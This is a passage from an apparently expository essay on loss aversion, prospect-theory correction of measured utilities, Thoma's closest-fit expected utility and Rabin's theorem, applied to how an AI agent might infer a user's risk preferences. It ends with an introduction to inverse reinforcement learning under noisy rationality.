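The calculation is rough because many of the studies paired their λ with a value curve other than the 1992 one. It still shows that the researchers' choice of average can determine whether the agent takes the bet, before the agent has any information about the user.

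Individuals also differ far more than these averages do. Brown and colleagues found both a mean and a median λ for the same participants in 85 cases. The means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71, so a few people with very strong loss aversion must have pulled the means up. Ruggeri and colleagues warn policymakers not to overlook the minority whose choices don't follow the usual pattern, such as people who take risks in every context.

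### Small stakes and rival explanations

The marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that the evidence does not support a general tendency to weight losses more than gains. In the endowment effect, one of the best-known findings in the field, people demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. *The case against loss aversion* (Collins, 2019) explains that inertia could produce this result without any special dislike of losses. Several experiments have also found that people treat gains and losses of small sums of money alike.

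Mrkva and colleagues replied in 2020 with very large samples that appeared to show loss aversion even for losses of €2 to €7. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, suspected that the method had produced this result. Mrkva and colleagues had offered participants a list of bets with the same gain but different losses, most of them smaller than the gain. One list had a gain of $100 and losses of $10, $25, $50 and $100. A person who weighs gains and losses equally should accept nearly every bet on such a list, so careless refusals make her look loss averse. Zeif and Yechiam calculate that someone who answered at random would appear to have a λ of about 3.5.

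In an online repeat of the small-stakes task with 400 people, the average λ was 1.59 when the losses rose steadily from one question to the next, as in the original, and 1.32 when the same questions came in random order. Five studies with 2,001 people in total then used losses that ranged equally far above and below the gain. Loss aversion disappeared for small amounts, was barely visible for losses averaging $40 (λ = 1.16) and was clearer at around $100 (λ = 1.54).

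If these results hold outside online experiments, an agent has little reason to assume that a user is loss averse about a $3 booking fee. It has somewhat more reason at $100, but an average λ of 1.54 would not be enough for her to refuse the even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. If value is proportional to money and probability weighting is ignored, as Zeif and Yechiam assumed, she should refuse that bet only if her λ exceeds 2.

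Her refusal might not be due to loss aversion at all. Thoma reports that the economists Glenn Harrison and Don Ross argued in 2017 that Quiggin's rank-dependent theory fits data from well-designed experiments better than prospect theory. Quiggin's theory has probability weighting but no loss-aversion parameter λ. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to money, the bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −$25, so a user with that risk function refuses it even though she gives losses no extra weight.

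An agent can begin to tell the two explanations apart by adding $100 to every outcome. The user now chooses between $100 for certain and an even chance of $300 or nothing. If only loss aversion made her refuse before, she should take this gamble, because neither outcome is a loss. If r(p) = p² explains her refusal instead, she should refuse again, since the gamble is worth only $75 to her. The test fails if she treats the certain $100 as already hers, because getting nothing then feels like losing $100.

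### Loss aversion without any risk of loss

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, argues that much of what looks like loss aversion and probability weighting is a response to complicated options. His participants saw each option as a set of 100 boxes containing different sums of money. A lottery paid the contents of one box chosen at random, while what Oprea calls a deterministic mirror paid the average of all 100. If 90 boxes contain $25 and ten contain nothing, the lottery gives a 90% chance of $25 and the mirror pays $22.50 for certain. A participant may have good reason to value the lottery at less than $22.50, but not the mirror.

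To measure loss aversion, he asked participants to choose between nothing and a set of boxes, half holding a $10 loss and half a gain. The gain rose by $2 with each question. When the gain is $16, the lottery version is an even chance of winning $16 or losing $10, which a loss-averse person may decline. The mirror version pays $8 − $5 = $3 for certain, so anyone who declines it gives up $3 for nothing.

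Participants showed signs of loss aversion in the mirrors too, even where no loss could occur. Those who showed the strongest patterns in the lotteries also tended to show the strongest in the mirrors. Oprea concludes that such behaviour reveals little about people's attitudes to losses and should be ignored when judging what is good for them. An agent that accepted this conclusion would ignore λ.

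Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, blame a confusing experiment instead. Three quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors at exactly what the mirrors paid out, but valued lotteries much as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

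Confused answers can look like the ones prospect theory predicts. Someone who gets confused and picks a figure near the middle of a scale from $0 to $25 will overvalue a 10% chance of $25, which is worth $2.50 on average, and undervalue a 90% chance, which is worth $22.50. Prospect theory predicts the same pattern for gains, but here it comes from answering near the middle of the scale.

Oprea (2025) argues in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the pattern still appears among participants who made no errors when measured by the mean instead of the median. Both sides can be right, since a minority who misjudge the mirrors can shift the mean without moving the median. In a shorter reply to the blog, Oprea also denies that he rejected prospect theory, which may describe choices accurately whether they come from preferences or mistakes.

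Researchers disagree about how often complexity explains ordinary refusals, and most of the published reanalysis concerns options with only gains or only losses. It is therefore unclear how much loss aversion is due to confusion. But nobody disputes that declining a certain $3 is a mistake, and an agent can prevent it by doing the arithmetic and showing the user the result.

### The case that it is a bias

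In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. The other group chose between the same programmes, described by how many people would die. Under one, 400 people would die, and under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

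The choices in this disease problem do not depend on λ, although many writers cite them as evidence of loss aversion. The first wording presents only gains, where λ does not apply. The second presents only losses, so λ multiplies the scores of both options equally and does not change their ranking. The 1992 value curve and probability weights predict both majorities without λ. If lives are counted as dollars, saving 200 scores 105.9 and the gamble scores 93.6. In the second wording, 400 deaths score −194.9 and the gamble scores −157.0, before multiplying by λ.

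The disease problem still matters for loss aversion because it shows that wording can move the reference point. If a user refuses a risk only when her agent calls the outcome a loss, her refusal is weak evidence about what she cares about. Ruggeri and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in hypothetical money choices in all 19 countries they studied. The psychologist David Mandel objected in 2014 that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the programmes are not equivalent and people may reasonably switch. His objection applies less to a money choice that states exact final amounts.

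Loss aversion may also be a bias because people misjudge how bad losses will feel. Deborah Kermer and colleagues reported in 2006 that participants expected losses in a gambling task to affect them more than equal gains. When they gambled, losing hurt less than they had predicted. They had overestimated how much they would dwell on a loss and underestimated how easily they would explain it away. If a user's λ comes from forecasts like these, an agent that refuses bets for her gives up money to spare her a feeling she mostly wouldn't have.

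Those experiments involved losses of only a few dollars, so they cannot show what it is like to lose a deposit on a house. Feelings are also hard to measure. Peter McGraw and colleagues found in 2010 that people asked to judge a loss on its own tend to compare it with other losses, which can hide any difference between losses and gains. When people judged both on a common scale, losses had the greater effect.

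Loss aversion costs people the most money when they consider each small risk separately, which psychologists call narrow framing. In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described offering a colleague a bet to win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets together.

The average total gain from a hundred plays is 100 × $50 = $5,000. The colleague would lose money only if he won 33 or fewer times, since 33 wins bring in $6,600 and 67 losses cost $6,700. The probability of that is about 1 in 2,300, and the probability of losing more than $1,000 overall is about 1 in 62,000.

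Loss aversion can explain both of the colleague's answers. If each dollar lost counts as much as 2.25 dollars gained, and we ignore the rest of prospect theory, one bet is worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 225 = −12.5. Two bets together give a 1/4 chance of winning $400, a 1/2 chance of winning $100 and a 1/4 chance of losing $200, for a value of 100 + 50 − 112.5 = +37.5. Under the full 1992 formula, two bets are still worth taking, but only barely (+2.7). A user who refuses the bets one at a time therefore loses out by her own standards, provided she cares only about the total.

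Samuelson thought the colleague's mistake was to accept the series. He proved that a person who maximises expected utility, and who would refuse one bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series, must refuse all 100. But if such a person would refuse the bet at every level of wealth, an argument that Matthew Rabin developed in 2000 implies that the value of an extra dollar to him falls by more than half with every $300 of wealth. He would then also turn down an even chance of losing $600 or winning any sum, however large. Since hardly anyone would do that, an ordinary user's refusal of the single bet is unlikely to express her attitude to her total wealth. If it expresses something she values, it must be something about losses themselves.

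An agent is well placed to avoid narrow framing because it makes many choices for the same user. It can assess a year of fares, warranties and insurance deductibles together, which the user would rarely do. But the $5,000 calculation assumes that the tosses are independent and that she can cover her losses along the way. Investments that all fall in the same crash aren't independent, so holding many of them doesn't give her the same protection against loss.

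It also assumes that only the total matters to her. Suppose she gets an alert after every toss, wins 50 times and loses 50 times. She wins $10,000 and loses $5,000, but if each lost dollar hurts 2.25 times as much as a gained dollar pleases her, the losses hurt as much as a gain of $11,250 would please her, which outweighs her winnings. If she saw only the final balance, she would have nothing to regret. Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters found in 1997 that people bet more when they made decisions and saw results for three rounds at a time instead of one. How often the agent reports may therefore affect both what the user chooses and how she feels about it.

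### The case that she values avoiding losses

Some losses do damage beyond the money itself. Yechiam (2018) points out that a loss that takes someone below a certain level can lead to further harm, such as financial ruin, so avoiding it is rational. He cites students who gave great weight to any drop in salary that would leave them unable to pay rent in their university town. A user who has promised her landlord $900 and has $950 in her account has good reason to refuse a bet that could cost her $100.

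Expected utility theory can handle this case without loss aversion, because missing the rent has a low utility. A loss makes the person miss the rent only if it takes their balance below a certain amount, whereas λ applies to any loss from the reference point. An agent that knew about the rent could therefore refuse this bet and accept the same one after payday, while an agent that only copied a fixed λ would treat both days alike.

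The stronger case for value is that falling short of expectations can be bad in itself, even when it has no further consequences. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed an influential model of this in 2006. In the model, a person's utility from an outcome c is

u(c | r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r))

where m(c) is what the outcome itself is worth to her, r is the outcome she expected, and μ measures how she feels about the difference. Losses affect μ more than gains do. If she was unsure what would happen, she compares the outcome with each possibility she had in mind, in proportion to its probability.

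Suppose m equals money, each dollar above expectations adds a further 1 to utility, and each dollar below them subtracts a further 3.5. These invented figures match a λ of 2.25 for someone who expected no change, since losing a dollar lowers her utility by 4.5 in total and gaining one raises it by 2. If a user with these preferences expected to decline the $200/$100 bet, accepting it is worth 0.5 × 400 − 0.5 × 450 = −25 and declining is worth 0, so she declines.

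If she had expected to take the bet, accepting is worth −137.5, because she compares a loss with the win she might have had. Backing out is worth −300, because she gives up a prize she had half expected. She therefore accepts. She makes opposite choices in the two cases, even though her values are the same and she has made no error in arithmetic.

Kőszegi and Rabin assume that she picks the best plan she would actually carry out. Here, that plan is to expect to decline and then do so, which leaves her at 0. Their model also implies that an agent can create losses by what it tells the user. If the agent tells her in March that a $400 refund is likely and the refund doesn't arrive, she may feel that she has lost $400, even though she never had the money.

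The model describes how utility might depend on expectations, but we can't tell from a person's choices whether the loss term reflects a real experience or a mistaken forecast. In *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence* (2023), Daniel Reck and Arthur Seibold analyse welfare under both interpretations. They apply the method to German workers, for whom the official retirement age acts as a reference point. How a policy change affects these workers' welfare depends partly on whether their loss aversion is a bias or a preference.

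The same approach can be tried on the $200/$100 bet. Let π be the share of the extra weight on losses that reflects real harm to the user, from 0 if it is all bias to 1 if it is all genuine. With true probabilities, a straight-line value for money and λ = 2.25, the bet is worth

0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 100 × (1 + 1.25π) = 50 − 62.5π

The agent should refuse the bet only if π is above 0.8. If λ is instead 1.955, the mean in Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis, the bet is worth taking even if all the extra weight on losses is genuine. So a typical user's loss aversion could be entirely reasonable and still not justify refusing this bet, although it would justify refusing a bet to win $150 or lose $100.

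Some people stand by their caution. Samuelson's colleague gave his greater dislike of losses as his reason and did not treat it as an error. Ruggeri and colleagues found that people who already knew about loss aversion answered almost all the questions much like everyone else. This could mean that people accept such tendencies in themselves, but it is equally consistent with a bias that persists after people learn about it. Thoma notes that some economists, including Camerer and colleagues (2003), do not count loss aversion as grounds for paternalist intervention.

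### Finding out about one user

An agent cannot determine from average results what a particular user's refusal means, but it could adapt checks from some of the experiments above. The table shows how the results would apply to a user who has refused the $200/$100 bet.

| Check | Suggests bias | Suggests value |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the same final amounts as gains, then as losses | Her answer changes | Her answer stays the same |
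| Offer a riskless mirror of the bet, which pays $50 for certain | She turns it down | She takes it but still refuses the bet |
| Show her the likely totals from 100 bets | She wants the agent to accept each one | She still refuses, and can explain why |
| Vary the size of the possible loss | She refuses even when a few dollars are at stake | She refuses once the loss would threaten rent or a plan |
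| Record how she expects a loss to feel, and how it does feel | She expected much worse | It was as bad as she expected, or had lasting effects |

The mirror is the clearest of these checks, because only a mistake can explain choosing nothing over a certain $50. Passing it is weaker evidence, since a user who can follow the arithmetic may still misjudge how a loss will feel. The record of her feelings tests this directly, but it takes time to build and will consist mostly of small losses. An agent should be reluctant to infer from her calm reaction to losing $20 that she would be as calm about losing $20,000.

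The checks may also give conflicting results. Sprenger (2026) compares three methods of identifying which risky choices a person could improve, and finds that they identify different choices and have conflicting implications for which risk preferences are legitimate. An agent that relied on one check could therefore label a preference as a bias when, under another check, it would count as something the person values.

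Suppose a user takes the mirror, refuses the single bet, and accepts 100 bets after seeing the likely totals. She evidently understands the sums, and her refusal came at least partly from looking at one bet at a time. If she then asks the agent to take the bets but report only the yearly balance, she may know that individual losses upset her and have found a way to avoid that distress and still get the money. The agent can follow her instruction without deciding whether her distress is a bias. An agent that removed λ from her measured utilities, as prospect-theory correction does, would also accept the bets, but it would have no reason to limit how often it reported the losses.

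## Can prospect theory measure a person's values and expected utility then make the choice?

Checks like these need a user who has time to answer questions, but an agent may have only a completed questionnaire or a record of past choices, with no chance to ask more. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, designed prospect-theory correction for decision analysts in that position.

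### From a patient's answer to a utility

Decision analysts traditionally use expected utility both to work out a client's utilities from her answers and to calculate which option is best for her. Bleichrodt and colleagues keep it for the calculation but use prospect theory to work out her utilities. They do so because that task is descriptive, meaning it depends on how she actually arrived at her answers.

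Suppose a patient has a chronic condition, and the only treatment will either restore her to full health or kill her. Her doctor asks how likely a cure would have to be for her to accept the treatment, and she says 90%. If full health has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, expected utility theory implies that living with the condition is worth 0.90 to her.

The correction starts from the assumption that she takes her present condition as her reference point. If the condition has utility u, a cure is a gain of 1 − u and death is a loss of u. Since she is indifferent at 90%, the weighted gain must equal the weighted loss:

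w⁺(0.9) × (1 − u) = λ × w⁻(0.1) × u

For any probability of cure p, this rearranges to the formula in a follow-up study, Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*:

u = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ·w⁻(1 − p))

With the 1992 parameters, w⁺(0.9) is 0.712 and w⁻(0.1) is 0.170, so u = 0.712 / (0.712 + 2.25 × 0.170) = 0.65. On this reading, the patient treated a 10% risk of death as if it were 17% and weighted the loss 2.25 times as heavily as a gain, so she asked for better odds than her view of the condition would justify.

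The agent now discards λ and the weights and compares the real options by expected utility. Suppose the treatment offers an 80% chance of a cure, which gives it an expected utility of 0.80. An agent that took her answer at face value would decline the treatment, since 0.80 is less than 0.90, but one that used the corrected figure would accept it. Accepting would expose her to a 20% chance of death, although she had said she would accept no more than 10%.

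The result depends on which descriptive theory the agent uses and on the size of λ. The table shows what the same answer of 90% implies under several assumptions, and what the agent would then do if a treatment offered an 80% or a 70% chance of a cure.

| How she arrived at her answer | Utility of the condition | 80% chance | 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.90 | Decline | Decline |
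| Prospect theory, λ = 1 (probability weighting only) | 0.81 | Decline | Decline |
| Prospect theory, λ = 1.31 | 0.76 | Accept | Decline |
| Rank-dependent utility, where u = w⁺(0.9) | 0.71 | Accept | Decline |
| Prospect theory, λ = 1.955 | 0.68 | Accept | Accept |
| Prospect theory, λ = 2.25 | 0.65 | Accept | Accept |

Any λ above about 1.05 is enough for the agent to accept the 80% treatment, but some people may not be even that loss averse. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, estimated the full theory from choices that undergraduates and MBA students made with real money, including real losses. Most of these students disregarded the loss frame and behaved as if they looked only at the net payment. Losing money in a laboratory is very different from risking death. But if the patient reasons as they did, she has no loss aversion for the formula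 to remove, and setting λ to 2.25 introduces a new bias.

### Does the correction make people's answers consistent?

The main argument for the correction is that two ways of measuring utility give different results. The doctor's question used the probability equivalence method, in which a person is given a sure outcome and names the chance of something better that would be equally good. In the certainty equivalence method, the person is given a gamble and names the sure outcome that would be equally good. Someone who says that $45 for sure is as good as an even chance of $100 should answer 50% when later asked what chance of $100 would be as good as a sure $45.

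Hershey and Schoemaker asked the same people linked questions of this kind in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (1985). They found that probability equivalence produces systematically higher utilities than certainty equivalence. Probability weighting alone can't explain this, because whatever weight a person gives to 50% should apply in both directions.

A change of reference point can explain why the two kinds of question give different answers. Bleichrodt and colleagues argue that people take their reference point from whichever option stays the same throughout the question. When that is the certain outcome, the gamble's worse outcome looks like a loss, so people demand a high probability of winning. When the gamble is fixed instead, people seem to take its worst outcome as the reference point. They then see every other outcome as a gain, so loss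 aversion (λ) doesn't affect their answer.

Bleichrodt and colleagues tested the correction in 2001 by asking the same participants both kinds of question. They analysed the answers of 48 people after excluding three others, two of whom had refused to make the trade-offs in another task. They report that the correction removed the discrepancies between the two methods.

The participants' answers give a rough idea of the size of the effect. The third person the researchers excluded answered nearly every question with a simple average, and those averages imply that the gambles paid either 40 or nothing. If so, the median participant would give up a certain 10 only for at least a 60% chance of 40. The table shows the utilities implied by the median answers, on a scale where 40 is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0. The corrected figures use the 1992 parameters.

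| Certain amount | Probability equivalence, uncorrected | Certainty equivalence, uncorrected | Probability equivalence, corrected | Certainty equivalence, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| 25 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

The correction almost closes the gap at 10 and 25, but at 15 it roughly halves the gap and reverses its direction. These figures use medians and straight lines drawn between the certainty equivalence answers, so they illustrate the result but don't replace the researchers' person-by-person analysis. They still support the method, because Tversky and Kahneman had estimated the parameters from different people answering different questions.

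In a 2005 study by Bleichrodt and colleagues, 65 economics students at the University of Murcia valued two health states by five methods, in five sessions at least a week apart. The researchers compared how well expected utility, prospect theory and several other theories, including rank-dependent utility, fitted the answers. Prospect theory fitted best overall, but it improved on expected utility only when a question included a certain outcome. When both options were risky, the researchers found no violations of expected utility for prospect theory to correct. They suggest that these students may have overweighted small probabilities less than people usually do.

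An agent that can choose its own questions could therefore avoid offering guaranteed outcomes and might not need to estimate λ. It could also use the trade-off method, which Wakker and Deneffe proposed in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* for people who distort probabilities. Suppose a gamble pays either $100 or $50. The interviewer cuts the $50 to $40 and asks how high the $100 must rise to make up for the cut, and the person answers $115. The interviewer then makes the same cut to a gamble that pays either $115 or $50, and she answers $132. The steps from $100 to $115 and from $115 to $132 each make up for the same cut at the same odds, so they must be worth the same to her, however she weights the odds. The method takes a few more questions than the standard ones and uses somewhat more complicated gambles.

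### Does the corrected utility capture what she cares about?

Thoma accepts for the sake of argument that expected utility is the right standard of rational choice and that prospect theory describes people accurately, but she still rejects the correction. Its defenders can present it as means paternalism, which overrides a person's choice of means for their own good while accepting their ends. That defence works only if the corrected utilities measure the person's ends, and Thoma doubts that they do.

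One reason is that people may care about features of a gamble that are not features of any outcome. The patient might dread the weeks of waiting for an operation that could kill her. Thoma imagines two people who make identical choices, so the same prospect-theory model fits both. One cares only about money and treats gambles as ways of getting it. The other also cares, for its own sake, about the probability of not making a loss. The correction may help the first person, but it ignores something the second one wants. An agent can't tell from choices alone which of the two it is working for.

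Economists often respond by redescribing the outcomes, so that "recovery" becomes "recovery after three weeks of dread". Thoma accepts that this may be possible in principle. But an agent would have to know which descriptions match the user's concerns, and it can't infer those from her choices either. Thoma also cites the philosophers Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley, who argue that preferences between gambles can themselves express a person's ends. If they are right, a person who violates the axioms may have conflicting ends. An agent that resolved the conflict for her would be choosing her ends, and "means paternalism" only permits interfering with how she pursues them.

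The parameter λ raises the same problem, which Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker anticipated. In a passage Thoma quotes, they distinguish loss aversion that depends on irrelevant changes of wording from intrinsic loss aversion, where a person has real reasons to mind a loss more than she would welcome an equal gain. They count intrinsic loss aversion as part of her true utility function and intend the correction to remove only the kind that depends on wording.

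Whether the agent should accept the 80% treatment for the patient depends on this distinction. If her loss aversion depends entirely on wording, the agent should accept any treatment with more than a 65% chance of a cure. If it is entirely intrinsic, the correction should remove only the probability weighting. The lowest acceptable chance is then 81%, so the agent should decline the treatment. The formula gives the same answer in both cases because it always removes the whole of λ. The agent could find out which case applies by describing the treatment to her in different ways, but an agent that can do that doesn't need the formula. Thoma adds that some people's ends may depend on how they see a situation, and that an analyst who rules this out is already restricting what they may care about.

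There is some evidence that the corrected numbers measure how much people value outcomes. Thoma cites two studies, published in 1999 and 2007, in which utilities estimated with prospect theory matched people's direct judgements of how strongly they preferred one riskless outcome to another. Utilities estimated with expected utility theory generally do not match these judgements. But the 2007 study covered only gambles with two possible gains and no losses, so it could not test the treatment of λ.

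Riskless questions also have biases. The usual riskless question in medicine is the time trade-off, which asks how many years of life a person would give up to spend the rest in full health. *Correcting Biases in Standard Gamble and Time Tradeoff Utilities* applied corrections to both time trade-offs and gambles in a study of six states of rheumatoid arthritis, with 45 healthy respondents. It gives arguments that time trade-off scores are too high. If so, a match between time trade-off and gamble scores would not prove that either was right.

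### Does it make her risk neutral about value?

Suppose none of these doubts applies, and 0.65 is exactly how much the patient values life with her condition, on a scale from death (0) to full health (1). Thoma argues that the agent would still have no right to maximise the probability-weighted average of such values. Doing so assumes that the patient should be risk neutral about value, which the axioms of expected utility theory do not require.

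Thoma makes this point with Cookie Monster, who violates none of the axioms. He values every cookie equally but is still cautious. Someone who gambled on his behalf would respect his love of cookies but override his caution, and would pursue his ends no better than he does himself. Thoma compares this to making a traveller take the right-hand road when he would have chosen the left-hand one, which leads to the same place just as well.

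The patient could be cautious in the same way. Under expected utility theory, her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility could be, for example, the square root of how much she values each outcome. Death stays at 0 and full health at 1, but the condition rises to √0.65 ≈ 0.81. She would then decline the 80% treatment without violating any axiom, even though she values her condition at only 0.65.

The agreement between the two measurement methods can't show whether an agent should average the corrected utilities. In the 2001 data, the methods gave corrected utilities of 0.35 and 0.36 for receiving 10 with certainty. The square roots of those utilities, 0.59 and 0.60, agree equally well. The experiment does support the correction as an account of how people answer questions.

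A defender could reply that the patient, unlike the Cookie Monster, does violate the axioms, and that λ and the probability weights are her mistakes. Thoma, who accepts the axioms for the sake of argument, agrees that a violation shows a mistake somewhere, but it doesn't follow that everything λ and the weights contribute is a mistake. That would be true only if everyone who violates the axioms were trying and failing to be risk neutral about value, which Thoma finds very unlikely because attitudes to risk vary so much between people. If the patient revised her answers to fit the axioms, some of her caution would probably remain, but we can't tell how much from her original answer.

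### Is there a rational self to recover?

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden raised a more basic objection in 2016. Methods like the correction treat a person as if she had a rational self with consistent preferences, and as if biases kept those preferences from showing in her choices. The three economists argue that such a self need not exist. Thoma reports that they also deny anyone has identified an error people make when they violate expected utility, as in Allais's example.

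The patient's case shows why an error may be hard to find. In the formula, she treats a 10% risk of death as if it were 17%. But if her doctor asks what a 10% risk means, she may correctly answer that ten in every hundred such patients die. If she still insists on those odds, the 17% describes her caution, and there is no false belief to correct. The utility of 0.65 may then not describe anything she has thought or would think after reflection.

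The criticism is weaker where the answers really conflict. In the 2001 data, the same amount had a utility of 0.60 or 0.38 for the median participant, depending only on which side of the comparison the interviewer fixed. Few people would defend that difference as an attitude to risk. An agent that needs a utility for the amount still has to choose one, even if there was no true figure to discover. Infante and his colleagues do give it good reason not to claim that its figure is what the user really wants.

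### Closest-fit expected utility and Rabin's theorem

In Thoma's alternative, closest-fit expected utility, the agent fits its model to the user's actual choices, so it doesn't need to assume a hidden rational self. Glenn Harrison and a colleague had suggested the same procedure in 2016. If the patient's only recorded answer is 90%, the closest-fitting model gives her condition a utility of 0.90, and the agent declines the 80% treatment, as she would. Thoma argues that anyone opposed to paternalism should prefer this method, because the correction based on prospect theory can change more of a person's choices than the axioms require.

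The procedure has a problem with small bets. By Rabin's theorem, applied earlier to Samuelson's colleague, even mild caution about small sums implies extreme caution about large ones. The blog post *Risk aversion does not explain people's betting behaviours* gives the example of Neville, who refuses an even chance of winning $55 or losing $50 whenever he owns less than $20,000.

1. Since he refuses, the next $55 can't add more to his utility than the last $50 did. If each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before, the dollar at the top of this range is worth at most 50/55, or 10/11, of the dollar at the bottom. The two are $105 apart.
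2. The same applies at every level of wealth up to $20,000. Starting from $15,000, 47 such steps lead to $19,935, where a dollar is worth at most (10/11)⁴⁷, or about 1.1%, of what it was worth at $15,000.
3. Let a dollar at $15,000 be worth 1. Adding up the steps, a gain of $5,040 is worth at most 1,143 to Neville. A loss of $1,500 costs him at least 2,937, because each dollar below $15,000 is worth more than 1.
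4. To make up the difference of 1,794 with dollars worth at most 0.011 each, he would need roughly another $158,000. With $15,000 to his name, he therefore refuses an even chance of losing $1,500 or winning $150,000.

Almost everyone who turned down the $55 bet would accept that one, but an agent that fitted a utility function to Neville's refusals of small bets would turn it down for him.

The effect is even stronger for a user who refuses an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. Suppose the agent uses an exponential utility function, u(x) = −e^(−ax), so that the user's wealth does not affect which bets it accepts. A higher a makes the agent more cautious, and the lowest value at which it does not favour this bet is 0.0048. At that value, the agent would also turn down an even chance of losing $145 or winning any amount, however large.

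It would also greatly overpay for insurance. Suppose the user has a 5% chance of losing $2,000, an average loss of $100. The table shows the most an agent would pay on her behalf to insure against the $2,000 loss.

| How the agent chooses | Highest premium |
|---|---|
| Copies the user, with the 1992 medians | $165 |
| Corrects, but keeps the 1992 value curve for losses | $66 |
| Corrects, with a logarithmic utility function over total wealth of $50,000 | $102 |
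| Fits an exponential function to the $200/$100 bet | $1,378 |

The $66 comes from a weakness in the correction. After removing λ and the probability weights, the agent still turns down insurance, even at its average cost, because the value curve has diminishing sensitivity to losses. Thoma notes that the correction leaves some dependence on the reference point. The formula for the patient avoids this problem because Bleichrodt and colleagues use a single utility function for outcomes and treat gains and losses as differences along it. An agent that corrects choices about money should do the same, because otherwise the correction will introduce a new inconsistency.

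The $1,378 figure is partly unfair to Thoma because it comes from fitting the model to a single bet, while Thoma would fit it to all of the user's choices. If the agent also knew that the user would pay $165 for the insurance, it would have evidence that the user is much less cautious. That choice fits a = 0.0005, about a tenth of the earlier value, and an agent using a utility function with a = 0.0005 would accept the $200/$100 bet.

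No exponential function fits both choices, so the result depends on how the agent measures closeness of fit, which Thoma's proposal doesn't specify. A long record of refused small bets will outweigh a few insurance decisions if the agent counts the choices it has to reverse, but the insurance decisions will outweigh the bets if it counts the money at stake. Even if the agent fits the function to the insurance decisions alone, it will refuse an even chance of losing $1,400 or winning any amount, however large.

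Readers of the blog post offered two reasons not to fit a model to refusals of small bets. One argued that a decision analyst whose client turned down such a bet would talk it over with her rather than treat the refusal as a considered preference. The analyst might describe the bet in terms of her total wealth, where the difference between ending up with $14,950 and $15,055 looks trivial. Another reader said he would refuse a favourable bet from a stranger, who probably knows something about the coin, but would accept the same bet if a trustworthy random number generator decided it. An agent that read his refusal as risk aversion would be mistaken about his beliefs rather than about how much he valued money.

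A third reader doubted that refusals of large bets are as rare as the argument assumes. He recalled Shane Frederick's 2005 study of cognitive reflection, in which a fairly large share of people preferred $500 for certain to a 15% chance of $1 million. Someone with that preference might approve of an agent that others would find absurdly cautious. But most people who refuse the $55 bet have given no sign of wanting such an agent, and an agent should not infer that they do just because they refused a small bet.

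### What an agent can still use

Rabin's theorem does not count against closest-fit expected utility when the model is fitted to choices like the one the agent has to make. A model fitted to a user's decisions about pensions and house insurance is a reasonable guide to her next decision about a pension. The agent should leave out her refusals of small bets when fitting the model, because they probably reflect something other than her attitude to her total wealth, such as loss aversion or distrust of the person offering the bet.

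The correction is still useful for measuring utility when the only evidence comes from questions that include a sure outcome. It reduces a known bias in those answers, and the 2001 experiment gives some reason to trust the correction's direction and rough size. It does not establish how much risk the user should take for what she values, so the agent would do better to treat the corrected result as one end of a range than as a replacement for her answer.

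The patient's range is 0.65 to 0.90. The corrected utility and her own answer both favour a treatment with a 95% chance of a cure, and both count against one with a 60% chance. They disagree about a treatment with an 80% chance, and neither theory gives the agent a rule for choosing between them.

One more answer from the patient would narrow the range. The agent could describe a 35% chance of living with her condition, with death otherwise, and ask what chance of full health, again with death otherwise, would be just as good. Under expected utility, an answer near 32% would support 0.90, and an answer near 23% would support 0.65. Neither option is certain, and in the Murcia experiment only the questions with a certain outcome needed correcting.

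## How can an AI agent learn what a person wants when the choices are inconsistent?

A well-chosen question may settle how one patient values her condition, but an agent that learns from a user's bookings, trades and purchases often has no such question to rely on. It must infer what the user wanted from what she did.

Computer scientists call this task inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer supplies a reward function, which scores outcomes, and the system searches for behaviour that earns a high score. In the inverse task, the system observes behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. This is difficult because a person's behaviour depends on her mistakes as well as her goals.

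### Why the agent needs a model of the user's mistakes

If the agent assumed that the user always picks the best option for her, a single slip would mislead it. Researchers therefore commonly assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they pick better options more often but sometimes slip at random. With two options, the usual formula is:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θd))

Here d is how much better accepting is for her than refusing, and θ measures how reliably she picks the better option. At θ = 0 she is equally likely to accept or refuse, and when θ is large she almost always picks the better option.

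Suppose she turns down the $200/$100 bet ten times in a row. If she valued every dollar equally, d would be 50, and the formula would give her at least an even chance of accepting each time. Ten refusals would then have a probability of at most 1 in 1,024, so the agent will conclude that losses matter more to her than gains. That may be true, but the agent would reach the same conclusion about someone who exaggerates losses by mistake every time, because the formula allows only for random errors, not for errors that always go the same way.

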